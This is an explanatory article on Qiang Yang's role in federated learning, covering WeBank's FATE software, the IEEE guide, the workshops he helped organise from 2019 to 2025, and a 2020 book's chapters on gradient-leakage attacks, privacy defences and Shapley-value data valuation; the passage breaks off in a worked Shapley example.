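# Qiang Yang and the federated learning workshops: how a research community was organised

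## What is federated learning, and what did Yang want it to do?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. The owners may be phones, companies or hospitals, and researchers call each of them a client or a party. Each party trains the model on its own machines, using its own data, and sends out only the changes to the model or some other intermediate result. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for phones. Qiang Yang, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, hoped banks, shops and hospitals that could not share their records with each other would use it to build models together. From 2019 he helped to organise a series of research workshops on the subject.

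Yang earned a first degree in astrophysics at Peking University and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland. He taught in Canada, joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 2001 and headed Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab from 2012 to 2014, according to HKUST(GZ)'s biography, *YANG Qiang 杨强*. He did much of his research on transfer learning, which adapts what a model has learned on one dataset to another. By 2019 he was both a professor at HKUST and chief AI officer of WeBank, an internet-only Chinese bank with more than 100 million customers, according to Swiss Re's *Qiang Yang*. He was also president of IJCAI's trustees from 2017 to 2019, according to its *Former Trustees serving on the Executive Committee*. IJCAI has run international AI conferences since 1969.

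Yang has worked at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) since April 2025. PolyU's *Prof. YANG Qiang* lists him as chief AI officer, chair professor and director of two institutes, one of them for federated learning. He still held those posts in June 2026, according to PolyU's *Professor Yang Qiang Featured in Global Views Monthly Interview* (2026). His interest in federated learning has extended to large language models. At a workshop in July 2025, he gave a keynote that PolyU (2025) reported under the title "Federated Learning meets Large Language Models".

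### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, began with a practical difficulty at Google. The best data for a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard are the words people type on phone keyboards, since chat messages read little like Wikipedia. But those words include passwords and private messages, which is a good reason not to collect them. Their algorithm, federated averaging, leaves the text on the phones and works in rounds:

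1. A server holds the current model, a long list of parameters written $w_t$, and picks a random fraction of the available phones.
2. The server sends $w_t$ to each phone it picked.
3. Each phone $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches. For every batch it works out the gradient, the list of numbers saying how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and adjusts the parameters a little accordingly. It may go through all its examples several times.
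4. The phone sends back its adjusted parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$.
5. The server takes a weighted average of what comes back, and the result is the starting model for the next round:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The sum runs over the phones in the round, and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold. Suppose two phones take part. One has 100 examples and returns 2.0 for some parameter, and the other has 300 and returns 4.0. The new value is ¼ × 2.0 + ¾ × 4.0 = 3.5.

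McMahan and colleagues warned that averaging two neural networks may not, in general, give a useful result. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full dataset than either network. Federated averaging meets this condition by giving every phone the same starting model in each round. Each phone does extra work to reduce communication, which is slow and expensive on mobile connections. The algorithm needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a version in which phones contribute a single gradient step per round.

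In April 2017, *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017) announced a test on Google's Android keyboard. A phone took part only while idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi.

### Data islands

All of this assumes many devices that hold the same kind of record, but Yang's problem involved a few companies that held different kinds. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) set out that problem. Yang wrote the paper with Yang Liu and Tianjian Chen of WeBank and Yongxin Tong of Beihang University, and it appeared in a journal of which he had been the founding editor.

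Yang and colleagues wrote that in most industries data exist as "isolated islands". A shop that wants to recommend products knows what its customers bought but not what they can afford, and the bank that does know won't share it. Competition, privacy worries and paperwork keep data separate, sometimes even between departments of one company. Usually, one firm collected data, another cleaned and merged them, and a third built models to sell. Yang and colleagues thought this practice could breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, because the people whose data were used might have no clear idea what the later models were for. They also pointed to Chinese laws of 2017 that put similar duties on internet businesses. They wanted the field to spend less effort on improving model performance, which occupied most AI researchers, and more on combining data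 in ways the law permits.

To achieve this, they broadened the term "federated learning" to cover "all privacy-preserving decentralized collaborative machine learning techniques", then divided it into types by how the parties' data overlap. For example, North Bank and a shop might serve the same city, while South Bank serves a distant region.

| Partners | People in common | Kinds of information in common | Type |
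|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank and South Bank | Few | Nearly all: income, spending, credit rating | Horizontal federated learning |
| North Bank and the shop | Most | Few: the bank has finances, the shop has browsing and purchases | Vertical federated learning |
| South Bank and the shop | Few | Few | Federated transfer learning |

The two banks can use federated averaging almost unchanged, with banks in place of phones. North Bank and the shop can't, because neither holds all the information the model needs about a customer. Suppose the shop wants to predict what each customer will spend. The bank computes its part of the prediction from income and credit rating, the shop computes its part from past purchases, and the prediction is the sum of the two. If the bank's part is 30, the shop's is 50 and the customer spent 100, the prediction is 20 too low. Both need that error to correct their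 own parameters, but neither may look at the other's records.

Yang and colleagues solved this with encryption and a third party. The bank and the shop first match their customer lists in encrypted form to find the customers they share. The third party, perhaps a government body or a piece of secure hardware, issues an encryption key that allows encrypted numbers to be added without decrypting them. The bank sends its encrypted part of each prediction to the shop, which adds its part, subtracts the true figure and returns the encrypted error. Each side uses that error to compute its encrypted gradient, hides it under a random mask and sends it to the third party, which decrypts it and sends it back. Each side then removes its mask and updates its parameters. Each ends up with half of the model, so they have to cooperate for every prediction.

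South Bank and the shop have too few shared customers for this, so they need transfer learning, Yang's older speciality. They can use the few customers they share to learn a common representation of both datasets, then apply it to customers that only one of them has.

How good does the joint model have to be? Yang and colleagues compared it with the model that the parties would get by pooling all their data in one place. Writing $V_{FED}$ for the accuracy of the federated model and $V_{SUM}$ for that of the pooled one, they said that an algorithm has δ-accuracy loss if

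$$|V_{FED} - V_{SUM}| < \delta$$

If the pooled model is right 90% of the time and the federated one 88%, any δ above two percentage points satisfies the condition. The linear version of the bank-and-shop procedure loses no accuracy, because each side receives exactly the gradients that pooled data would have given. More complicated models need approximations to work under encryption, which lose some accuracy.

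The definition is more useful to an engineer than to a bank deciding whether to join. It compares the federated model with one trained on pooled data, an option the bank has already ruled out. The bank's actual alternative is a model trained on its own data alone, which the formula doesn't include. The formula also doesn't measure privacy. A separate condition requires that no party expose its data to the others, but what counts as exposure varies from case to case. Gradients, for example, can leak information about the data behind them, a problem discussed in Yang's 2020 book.

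The largest ambition in the 2019 article was commercial. The authors called federated learning "not only a technology standard but also a business model". They imagined "data alliances" of companies that would train shared models, record the models' performance on something like a blockchain, and pay members according to their contributions. They gave no formula for measuring a contribution. Some of their proposed uses fit the word "learning" only loosely. For example, to catch people who borrow from one bank to repay another, two banks would encrypt their lists of borrowers and look for names on both, without training a model.

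Alliances between organisations have been slower to arrive than federated learning systems on phones. The interview study *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) found that the most prominent working examples were still on people's devices, and that there was less research on learning between organisations.

### Who had the idea?

In August 2019, after a workshop at that year's IJCAI conference, WeBank stated in a press release, *IJCAI 2019 in the Spotlight*, that the idea of using federated machine learning for data confidentiality and user privacy "was coined by WeBank in China". Six months earlier, its chief AI officer and two WeBank colleagues had written of a framework "first proposed by Google in 2016".

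Taken literally, the press release is wrong, because privacy was among Google's reasons from the beginning. McMahan and colleagues gave the sensitivity of phone data as a motive in the abstract of their 2016 paper. The claim is also wrong if WeBank meant confidentiality between companies rather than the privacy of phone users. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues had already built a system that provided this at Data61, an Australian research organisation, and described it in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (2017). Two organisations with different information about the same people used encryption to train a model together through a coordinator. On problems with millions of records, the model was as accurate as one trained on pooled data. Their suggested users included banks and insurers looking for fraud. Yang and colleagues cited this work in their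 section on vertical federated learning, and the procedure they described there also has two organisations and a coordinator.

Yang credited Google again that December in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote with many others. The paper traced the term to McMahan's group, and traced to early-1980s cryptography the wish to learn from many owners' data without exposing it. Even "horizontal" and "vertical" were already established words for ways of splitting a dataset. The contribution of Yang's group was to bring all these cases under Google's term, add transfer learning as a further case for partners who have little in common, and argue that companies should care.

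### WeBank's software and the IEEE guide

WeBank's AI department built FATE (Federated AI Technology Enabler), a software platform for training models between companies, and released the code in early 2019. That June, The Linux Foundation (2019), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, adopted FATE, with Tencent and an arm of the retailer JD among the first backers. Yang chaired the project's technical steering committee. UnionPay and three of China's big state banks had joined the committee by mid-2021, according to the project's own history, FATE (2021).

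Encryption made the software slow. Liu, Fan and colleagues, with Yang as corresponding author, timed it in *FATE* (2021) on ten million records split between two parties. One pass of logistic regression, a standard statistical model, took 28 seconds with ordinary software on pooled data and 2,267 seconds with FATE on a cluster, about 80 times as long. At that size, a method built on decision trees took nearly the same time with both. Public development seems to have stopped since. In November 2026, Enterprise DNA's *FATE*, an automated directory that reads the project's GitHub page, showed that the last release was in July 2024 and that the code had not changed for 724 days. Companies may still be running it or developing private versions.

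In December 2018 the IEEE, an engineers' association that also issues technical standards, approved a project on federated learning, P3652.1, which WeBank had initiated. Yang chaired the working group. The IEEE published the standard in March 2021 as IEEE 3652.1-2020, and it remains active (IEEE, 2021). It covers much of the same ground as the 2019 article: a definition of federated learning, the categories and when each applies, ways to evaluate performance, and the relevant regulation. But it is a guide, which in IEEE usage means that it suggests approaches and does not require anyone to follow them. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has since cited it as useful for its own work on federated learning systems. The IEEE's own introduction to the subject, *Federated learning*, credits Google with the technique.

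Synced (2019), a news site on AI, described WeBank as popularising federated learning through software, standards and academic meetings. Many of those meetings were conference workshops, small events that researchers run alongside a large conference, usually for a day, with their own speakers and call for papers. Researchers in a young field use workshops to meet each other and show unfinished work before the main conference has reviewers who know the subject. Avent and colleagues recalled that the need for a survey of the field's open problems became clear at a stand-alone workshop at Google's Seattle office in June 2019. Researchers from 25 institutions went on to write the survey.

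## Which workshops did Yang organise, and what was his part in each?

Yang helped organise or steer at least four workshops on federated learning between 2019 and 2022. Three accompanied IJCAI conferences, and one accompanied the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He also had a prominent speaking role at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2019, which six other people organised.

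### Macao, August 2019

WeBank first held an event in China, a seminar on federated learning and data privacy on 24 March 2019. The bank organised it with its research institute at Shenzhen University. Yang was among the speakers, according to CCF (2019), the Chinese computing society that hosted the seminar.

The first workshop at an international conference followed in Macao on 12 August, during IJCAI. Its organisers named it the 1st International Workshop on Federated Machine Learning for User Privacy and Data Confidentiality, although Google had held its Seattle workshop two months earlier. IJCAI's *Workshops* lists five organisers: Yang, Yang Liu of WeBank, Fausto Giunchiglia of the University of Trento, Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, and Shiqiang Wang of IBM. Yang is listed first, under his university affiliation rather than WeBank. He already had considerable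 standing at the conference as president of IJCAI's trustees.

The organisers wanted work on machine learning that complies with the GDPR, "both in the centralized and distributed setting". This scope was wider than federated learning, so a paper about protecting privacy in a single pooled dataset would have qualified.

Most of what is known about the day comes from WeBank's press release. Yang gave the opening remarks, and Jakub Konečný of Google and Shahrokh Daijavad of IBM gave the keynotes. Lixin Fan, WeBank's principal AI scientist, moderated a panel on where the field should go next. Six of the seven panellists WeBank named worked for companies, including Huawei and a venture capital firm. The seventh was Benny Pinkas, a professor at Bar-Ilan University. WeBank, a host of the event, estimated that more than 100 "leading scholars" attended.

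Four days later, Yang chaired a panel on AI and user privacy at the main conference. In its description of the panel, IJCAI (2019) presented federated learning as one of the new ways to comply with privacy law. Its suggested questions included how to value data and how the economics of a data federation might work. Yang and his colleagues had raised the same matter in their article that year.

### Vancouver, December 2019

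Researchers from Google and WeBank helped organise a workshop on 13 December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The *Workshop on Federated Learning for Data Privacy and Confidentiality* lists six organisers: Fan and Liu of WeBank, Konečný and Brendan McMahan of Google, Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University, and Han Yu. Yang appears only among the invited speakers.

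Yang's personal role was distinct from WeBank's. The company described itself as a co-organiser, and Fan and Liu both worked in the AI group that Yang led, so he could easily be credited with more than he did. McMahan's group at Google had as many people on the committee as WeBank did.

The organisers argued on the workshop's page, *International Workshop on Federated Learning for User Privacy and Data Confidentiality* (2019), that research was moving slowly because even simple experiments were hard to set up realistically, especially for academics, who rarely have real users' data. They pointed researchers to three free tools: WeBank's FATE, Google's TensorFlow Federated, and LEAF, a collection of datasets naturally divided by user. They also promised a prize for the best contribution with code to reproduce its results.

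Authors could submit anonymous papers of up to four pages. The call listed eleven suggested topics. The first was training algorithms that need little communication and tolerate non-IID data (data whose statistical pattern differs between parties). The eighth was incentive mechanisms, which are rules for rewarding parties so that they join and contribute good data. The organisers accepted 33 papers and selected twelve of them for ten-minute talks. Yang co-wrote four of the 33.

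Fan opened the day, and Yang gave the first of eight invited talks, speaking on federated learning in recommendation systems. The copied programme matches NeurIPS's own entries for Fan's *Opening remarks* (2019) and the talks by Ramage (2019) and Popa (2019).

One of the other talks took issue with the averaging step at the heart of Google's method. Max Welling, of the University of Amsterdam and the chip company Qualcomm, argued that each device should report how certain it is of a parameter as well as the parameter's value. Synced's *Dr Max Welling on Federated Learning and Bayesian Thinking* (2019) printed excerpts. A device with a great deal of data will usually have a narrow range of plausible values, and a device with little data a wide one. Welling called it "silly" to average the two. In the simplest case, where both uncertainties follow a normal curve, the standard remedy is to weight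 each value by one over its variance:

$$w = \frac{w_1/\sigma_1^2 + w_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose one device estimates a parameter as 2.0 with a variance of 1, and another estimates it as 4.0 with a variance of 3. The plain average is 3.0, but the weighted average is 2.5, closer to the estimate with the lower variance. Federated averaging applies one weight to a device's whole model, whereas Welling's approach can weight each parameter separately.

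He also thought a device could save bandwidth by rounding off the parameters it is unsure about, and could reveal less about its data by sending a single random draw from its range of plausible values instead of the whole range. Researchers had worked on many of these ideas two at a time, he said, but nobody had combined them all.

Yang moderated the closing panel, which had only 20 minutes for its six members. They included Welling, Daniel Ramage of Google and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. McMahan then closed the workshop.

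That evening, WeBank held a reception called WeBank AI Night in a hotel ballroom. Yang gave the welcome speech, and before the award ceremony began the bank announced partnerships with Tencent's cloud business and with Mila, the Quebec AI institute then headed by Yoshua Bengio. In a press release about the partnerships (WeBank, 2019), Yang repeated his article's case for federated learning and added that it was already in use in finance and healthcare.

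The ceremony was part of a company's event, but none of the four awards went to that company or to Google. The two distinguished papers came from Oracle Labs and from researchers at Harvard and Yale. Both distinguished student papers had authors at Carnegie Mellon, one with co-authors at Bosch and the other with a co-author at the University of Tokyo. A prize for reproducible work had been promised, but none of the four awards had that name.

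The attendance figure usually given for the Vancouver workshop is 400. It appears in WeBank's *NuerIPS 2019* (2019) and, in almost the same words, in Synced, so both probably come from one source. If both of WeBank's estimates are roughly right, the audience in Vancouver was up to four times the size of the one in Macao.

### Yokohama, postponed and moved online

Yang was steering committee chair for the IJCAI 2020 workshop, which meant overseeing its direction. The call for papers, *International Workshop on Federated Learning for User Privacy and Data Confidentiality* (2020), lists 14 organisers, five of them from WeBank. Fan was a general co-chair with Martin Pelikan of Apple. Han Yu and Yiran Chen of Duke University ran the programme.

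The organisers set three challenges in the call. The first, compliance, was whether a system met the legal requirements and protected both the data and the model. The second, collaboration, was whether it connected business partners in different industries and helped them get more from their data. The third, incentives, was whether it would encourage parties to keep taking part and promote "a stable and win-win business ecosystem".

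Yang's 2019 article raises the same concerns in the same commercial language. The call for the NeurIPS workshop also listed incentives, but as one of many research topics and well below training algorithms. At IJCAI they were among the main aims. Yang may well have been responsible for the change, since a steering chair helps set a workshop's direction. But the IJCAI call lists no author, and several of his WeBank colleagues were on the committee and could also have been responsible.

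WeBank's influence is easier to see in a special track for papers that tested their methods on benchmark datasets. The datasets were on the website of FedAI, WeBank's federated learning network, and two of the three people who ran the track, Di Jiang and Yang Liu, worked for the bank. Shared datasets help a young field by letting researchers compare methods on the same data, but they also let whoever supplies the data decide which problems count as typical. The track had its own award, in addition to those planned for the best paper and the best student paper. Reviewers for the workshop could see authors' names, unlike those at NeurIPS.

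The organisers had planned to meet in Yokohama on 13 July 2020, but the pandemic delayed the whole conference until January 2021. IJCAI (2021) included the workshop in its programme, and its online schedule listed one session for it, from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m. Japanese time on 8 January. SAIL (2021), a research group at the University of Arkansas, reported that one of its members had presented a paper at the workshop, though it dated the talk 7 January. Yang was also on a panel about AI in finance at the main conference the following week.

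NeurIPS had held another federated learning workshop in December 2020, with McMahan as a keynote speaker. Yang's known part in it was small. The programme, NeurIPS's *International Workshop on Scalability, Privacy, and Security in Federated Learning* (2020), lists a paper he co-wrote with 19 others about FedML, a software library and benchmark.

### AAAI 2022

Yang was steering chair again for the AAAI workshop on "trustable, verifiable and auditable" federated learning. Federated learning raises these concerns because a bank or hospital that trains a model with others can't inspect their records, so it can't easily tell whether a partner has used bad data or tampered with its updates. It also has to trust that the shared model works and that its contribution will earn a fair reward.

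The call for papers, *International Workshop on Trustable, Verifiable and Auditable Federated Learning* (2021), listed Yang first among nine organisers. Its 18 topics included incentive mechanisms, vertical federated learning and federated transfer learning. The last two were central to Yang's account of the field, but the 2019 NeurIPS call had not listed them.

Sin G. Teo of Singapore's Institute for Infocomm Research, Han Yu and Lixin Fan co-chaired the workshop. They also wrote the account of it in a round-up of that year's AAAI workshops by Aha, Alderucci and colleagues. They dated the online meeting 2 March 2022, a day after the workshop programme officially ended. Time zones may explain the difference, since the conference had been planned for Vancouver and two of the co-chairs worked in Singapore.

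There were five invited talks:

- Dusit Niyato of NTU spoke on reliable federated learning for mobile networks.
- Bingsheng He of the National University of Singapore discussed the design of federated learning systems.
- Lingjuan Lyu of Sony AI asked how to make a system private, robust and fair at once.
- Dacheng Tao of JD.com presented a way to train personalised models with less communication.
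- Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain dealt with the difficulty of distributing training data privately.

Chaoyang He and colleagues won the best paper award for a method that handles unlabelled data and differences between parties' data. Chen Chen and colleagues won the student award for work on resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Chengyi Yang and colleagues won the application award for an incentive scheme for natural gas companies in different cities, which would jointly train a model to spot safety hazards in images. This project was close to what Qiang Yang had hoped for from the field.

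According to the organisers, participants agreed that interest was growing in universities and companies but that many problems remained open. The organisers also reported that participants found the meeting useful and that many wanted to come to another. The organisers gave no attendance figure, though those of several other AAAI workshops that year did.

### Who carried the series on?

Yang was still an organiser in July 2022, when IJCAI in Vienna hosted a workshop on trustworthy federated learning. IJCAI's *Accepted Workshops* (2022) lists him with Han Yu, Zehui Xiong, Lixin Fan, Boi Faltings and Randy Goebel, and gives none of them a special title. In their call, *International Workshop on Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2022), the organisers imagined data owners forming communities of their own accord, with "healthy market mechanisms" to help them work together. The suggested topics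 included auctions.

The other five organisers edited the proceedings, *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Goebel, Yu and colleagues, 2023), without Yang. The book contains 11 papers from 12 submissions. This high acceptance rate may apply only to a second round of selection, after the workshop's own. The organisers had said in the call that they would invite only some of the accepted papers for the book, and that reviewers would read the extended versions again.

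After that, Yang's known appearances were as a speaker. In December 2022 he gave the first lecture at a school in Singapore, again on trustworthy federated learning, and Han Yu gave the second, according to AI Technology School's *Program Schedule* (2022).

By the end of 2023 the workshops had a new subject, foundation models, which are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Workshop on Federated Learning in the Age of Foundation Models* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) brought the subject to NeurIPS. Its seven organisers included Fan and Han Yu but not Yang. Yu also helped organise the next year's workshop, *International Workshop on Federated Foundation Models in Conjunction with NeurIPS 2024* (Karimireddy, Li and colleagues, 2024), and Yang was again not an organiser. Karimireddy and colleagues argued that as foundation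 models became the norm, researchers would worry less about designing models and more about training them privately on scattered data. Yang gave the 2024 workshop's first keynote, *Federated Large Language Models and Their Applications* (2024), and co-authored one of its papers.

Yu was also one of six organisers of a workshop on federated learning with generative AI in Montreal in August 2025. IJCAI (2025) does not list Yang among them. Yu is the only person who helped to organise all eight workshops in the table below, and so is the most likely person to have kept the series going from year to year.

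A copy of the series' home page, *Research Programmes*, lists 44 events from 2019 to 2026. More than one team organised them, since they include Google's Seattle workshop and a summit held by the makers of another software framework. The latest two are a workshop on foundation models in Dubai and one at a computer security conference in Bangalore, both in 2026. The page does not name the organisers of any event. There is no confirmed record of what Yang did, if anything, at the AAAI workshop of 2021, the IJCAI workshops of 2021 and 2023, the 2024 workshop on foundation models that IJCAI (2024) lists, or the two events of 2026. He may have had a part in one of the 2021 events, which is abbreviated FTL, because those letters usually stand for federated transfer learning, his speciality.

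| Conference and date | Workshop title | Yang's documented role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI, Macao, 12 August 2019 | 1st International Workshop on Federated Machine Learning for User Privacy and Data Confidentiality | Organiser; gave opening remarks | IJCAI; WeBank |
| NeurIPS, Vancouver, 13 December 2019 | Workshop on Federated Learning for Data Privacy and Confidentiality | Invited speaker and panel moderator; not an organiser | NeurIPS; workshop programme |
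| IJCAI 2020, online, 8 January 2021 | International Workshop on Federated Learning for User Privacy and Data Confidentiality | Steering committee chair | Call for papers |
| AAAI, online, 2 March 2022 | International Workshop on Trustable, Verifiable and Auditable Federated Learning | Steering chair | Aha and colleagues |
| IJCAI, Vienna, 23 July 2022 | International Workshop on Trustworthy Federated Learning | One of six organisers; did not edit the proceedings | IJCAI; Goebel and colleagues |
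| NeurIPS, New Orleans, December 2023 | Workshop on Federated Learning in the Age of Foundation Models | Not an organiser; no other role confirmed | Chen and colleagues |
| NeurIPS, Vancouver, 15 December 2024 | International Workshop on Federated Foundation Models | Keynote speaker; not an organiser | Yang; Karimireddy and colleagues |
| IJCAI, Montreal, 18 August 2025 | International Workshop on Federated Learning with Generative AI | Not an organiser; no other role confirmed | IJCAI |

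## What does the 2020 book say about privacy and incentives?

In November 2020 Springer published *Federated Learning: Privacy and Incentive*, a 286-page collection that Yang edited with Lixin Fan and Han Yu. Springer called it a self-contained introduction for readers in universities and companies who knew some linear algebra, calculus and neural networks, and suggested that a background in financial technology and marketing would help. Several chapters are research papers with proofs and experiments, so a newcomer would probably need more background than that.

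The table of contents lists eight chapters on privacy, seven on incentives and four on applications. Incentives had been only a minor topic at the NeurIPS workshop a year earlier.

Yang, an editor of the book, also wrote the chapter *Federated Recommendation Systems* with Liu Yang, Ben Tan and colleagues (2020), and he co-wrote the papers on which at least three other chapters are based.

Three chapters match talks at the IJCAI 2020 workshop, according to an unofficial copy of its programme, *Ijcai Notification*. They are a survey of threats, a method for coping with badly labelled data, and "Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning", which won the workshop's best paper award. The workshop had 14 talks, and most of the others have no obvious counterpart in the book. The book appeared two months before the workshop, so the chapters didn't grow out of discussions there. Lyu, Yu and Yang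 (2020) had already posted their survey, *Threats to Federated Learning*, that March.

### How gradients give data away

Each party calculates its gradients from its private records, so someone who receives the gradients can sometimes run the calculation backwards.

The simplest case is a single layer of a neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight and then adds a constant called the bias. The gradient for each weight is the layer's error signal multiplied by the input. The gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. With an input of (2, 5) and an error signal of 0.3, a party would send:

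$$\nabla_w = 0.3 \times (2, 5) = (0.6,\ 1.5), \qquad \nabla_b = 0.3$$

Dividing the first by the second gives (2, 5). If a customer had missed 2 payments and held 5 credit cards, whoever runs the server would now know both facts.

Recovering the input is harder when an update covers several records. Suppose the party adds a second customer, with an input of (4, 1) and an error signal of 0.1. The summed gradients are now (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives (2.5, 4), a blend of the two customers' inputs that matches neither.

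The book's second chapter describes an attack that also works on deeper networks and on small groups of records. The attacker needs the shared model, which every participant has, and one party's gradient:

1. The attacker makes up a random image and a random label for it.
2. The attacker runs them through the model and computes the gradient they produce.
3. The attacker measures how far this gradient is from the real one.
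4. The attacker adjusts the image and label to reduce the distance, and repeats the process.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the image $x'$ and label $y'$ that minimise

$$\lVert \nabla W(x', y') - \nabla W \rVert^2$$

As the gradients converge, the made-up image usually comes to resemble the private one. In the chapter's experiments, the attack recovered handwritten digits, house numbers and faces almost exactly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier attack. The attack also recovered most of the wording of sentences used to train a language model. But the experimenters had made the image networks easier to attack by replacing a common component with a smoother one to compute the second derivatives the method needs.

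Labels can leak without any search. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible diagnoses, and the third is correct. The gradients at the output are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Only the correct diagnosis has a negative gradient, so the attacker can tell which one it is.

### What the defences cost

A party can add random noise to its gradients before sending them. In the second chapter's tests, noise with a variance of 0.0001 did not stop the attack, and at 0.001 the stolen images had flaws but were still recognisable. The attack failed once the variance exceeded 0.01, by which point the noise had begun to reduce the model's accuracy.

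How much noise is enough? Fan, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, an earlier version of the third chapter with Yang as last author, tried to answer this with a theorem. They wrote the attack as an equation, $B x = W$, where $B$ holds the bias gradients and $W$ the weight gradients. If the party adds noise $E_B$ to $B$, the attacker's error stays within a known limit as long as

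$$\lVert B^{-1} E_B \rVert < 1$$

In the one-layer example $B$ is 0.3, so the condition holds for noise smaller than 0.3. Noise of 0.1 would raise the bias gradient to 0.4, and the attacker would get (1.5, 3.75) instead of (2, 5), with both values 25% too low.

Fan and colleagues concluded that noise larger than the gradient is guaranteed to defeat reconstruction. The theorem doesn't quite show this. It proves a limit on the error when the noise is small, but the lack of such a limit for larger noise doesn't prove that every attack fails. With noise of 0.4 on the bias gradient alone, the attacker in the example would get about (0.86, 2.14). Both numbers are wrong, but their ratio is still 2 to 5. A real system would also add noise to the weight gradients, which would disturb the ratio.

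In Fan and colleagues' experiments, noise on this scale reduced accuracy by more than 20% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and by more than 5% on handwritten digits.

The two chapters disagree about whether sending fewer gradients protects privacy. In the second chapter, setting more than about 20% of the gradients to zero, starting with the smallest, made the stolen images unrecognisable. Other researchers had discarded over 99% without losing accuracy, so this defence seemed unlikely to make the model less accurate. In the other chapter, Fan and colleagues tested a similar method that shares only 5% or 30% of the gradients, and found it vulnerable. They started their attack from a patterned image instead of random noise because earlier work had found that this succeeds more often. That may explain some of the difference, but a real attacker could make the same choice,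 so the defence is not very safe.

Encryption is the strongest defence in principle, because it hides each party's gradients from the server, but it takes more time and communication. Fan and colleagues cited one encrypted system that had to send two to three times as much data, and encryption had also slowed WeBank's own software.

Fan and colleagues proposed hiding part of the model instead. Each party's network has a public branch, which learns the task, and a private branch, whose parameters the party never shares. The private branch learns to match each class to a random binary code. Training this branch changes the gradients of the layers that both branches use, so the gradients a party sends contain a disturbance that an attacker can't subtract. Because the codes also help the network tell classes apart, the disturbance does less harm than random noise.

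They scored each defence by multiplying the model's accuracy by the attacker's error, then averaging over different strengths of protection. On CIFAR-10, when a party computed its gradient from a single image, their method scored 0.69 and adding noise scored 0.57. When the attacker wanted only the image's label, the scores were 0.24 and 0.00, so even their method protected labels poorly in this setting.

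### Does privacy hold in practice?

Even encryption does not fully protect privacy, because each party must eventually learn its own gradient. Li, Bao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* how a party could exploit this in vertical federated learning, using the procedure in WeBank's FATE as their example.

In the earlier example of the bank and the shop, the bank's encrypted part of the prediction was 30 and the error was −20. If the shop's data for this customer is the number 2, the shop's gradient is 2 × −20 = −40, ignoring a small correction whose size the shop knows. The shop divides −40 by 2 to recover the error, then works out that the bank's part was 30.

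The shop needs at least as many independent columns of data as there are customers in a batch. Li and colleagues pointed out that the shop could invent random columns, which the model would learn to ignore.

The 30 alone doesn't reveal the customer's income and credit rating, since many combinations would produce it. But the shop can get more equations by comparing successive rounds and sending test queries to the finished model. It would generally also need to know a few of the bank's true values to solve for the rest. Li and colleagues assumed that the shop follows every step of the agreed procedure, so the bank would have no misbehaviour to detect.

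In *The Federation Strikes Back*, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks and defences from roughly the previous five years. They concluded that federated learning's basic premise, that sending updates in place of data protects privacy, fails in a wide variety of settings. A participant can be the attacker, but the server is especially well placed to attack because it can watch one party's updates over time and choose which parameters to send back.

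*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, an experimental study by Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), is evidence on the other side. One reason to take it seriously is that in federated averaging the server sees only the model at the start and end of a party's training, rather than individual gradients. As Zhao and colleagues noted, this hides the intermediate steps from an attacker.

The danger therefore depends heavily on the setup. A hospital that sends the gradient from one patient's scan takes a serious risk. A bank that trains on thousands of records before sending an update is probably much safer, but it has no guarantee of privacy without a further defence.

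### What is each party's data worth?

The incentive chapters start from the problem of how companies can divide the income from a model they train together. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of one of these chapters, gives the example of insurers training a risk model. The insurers may be competitors, and they won't join unless they agree on the split.

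Wang and colleagues used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint gain. Imagine that the parties join one at a time. Each receives whatever its arrival adds, and its final share is the average over every order in which they could arrive. For party $i$ among $N$ parties,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of arrival, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parties that arrive before $i$, and $v$ is the value of the model that a given set of parties can train.

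Suppose A and B hold identical data, which improve a model's accuracy by 6 points whether one or both of them take part. C's data are worth nothing alone, but any group with C and at least one of the others gains 12 points. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
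| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

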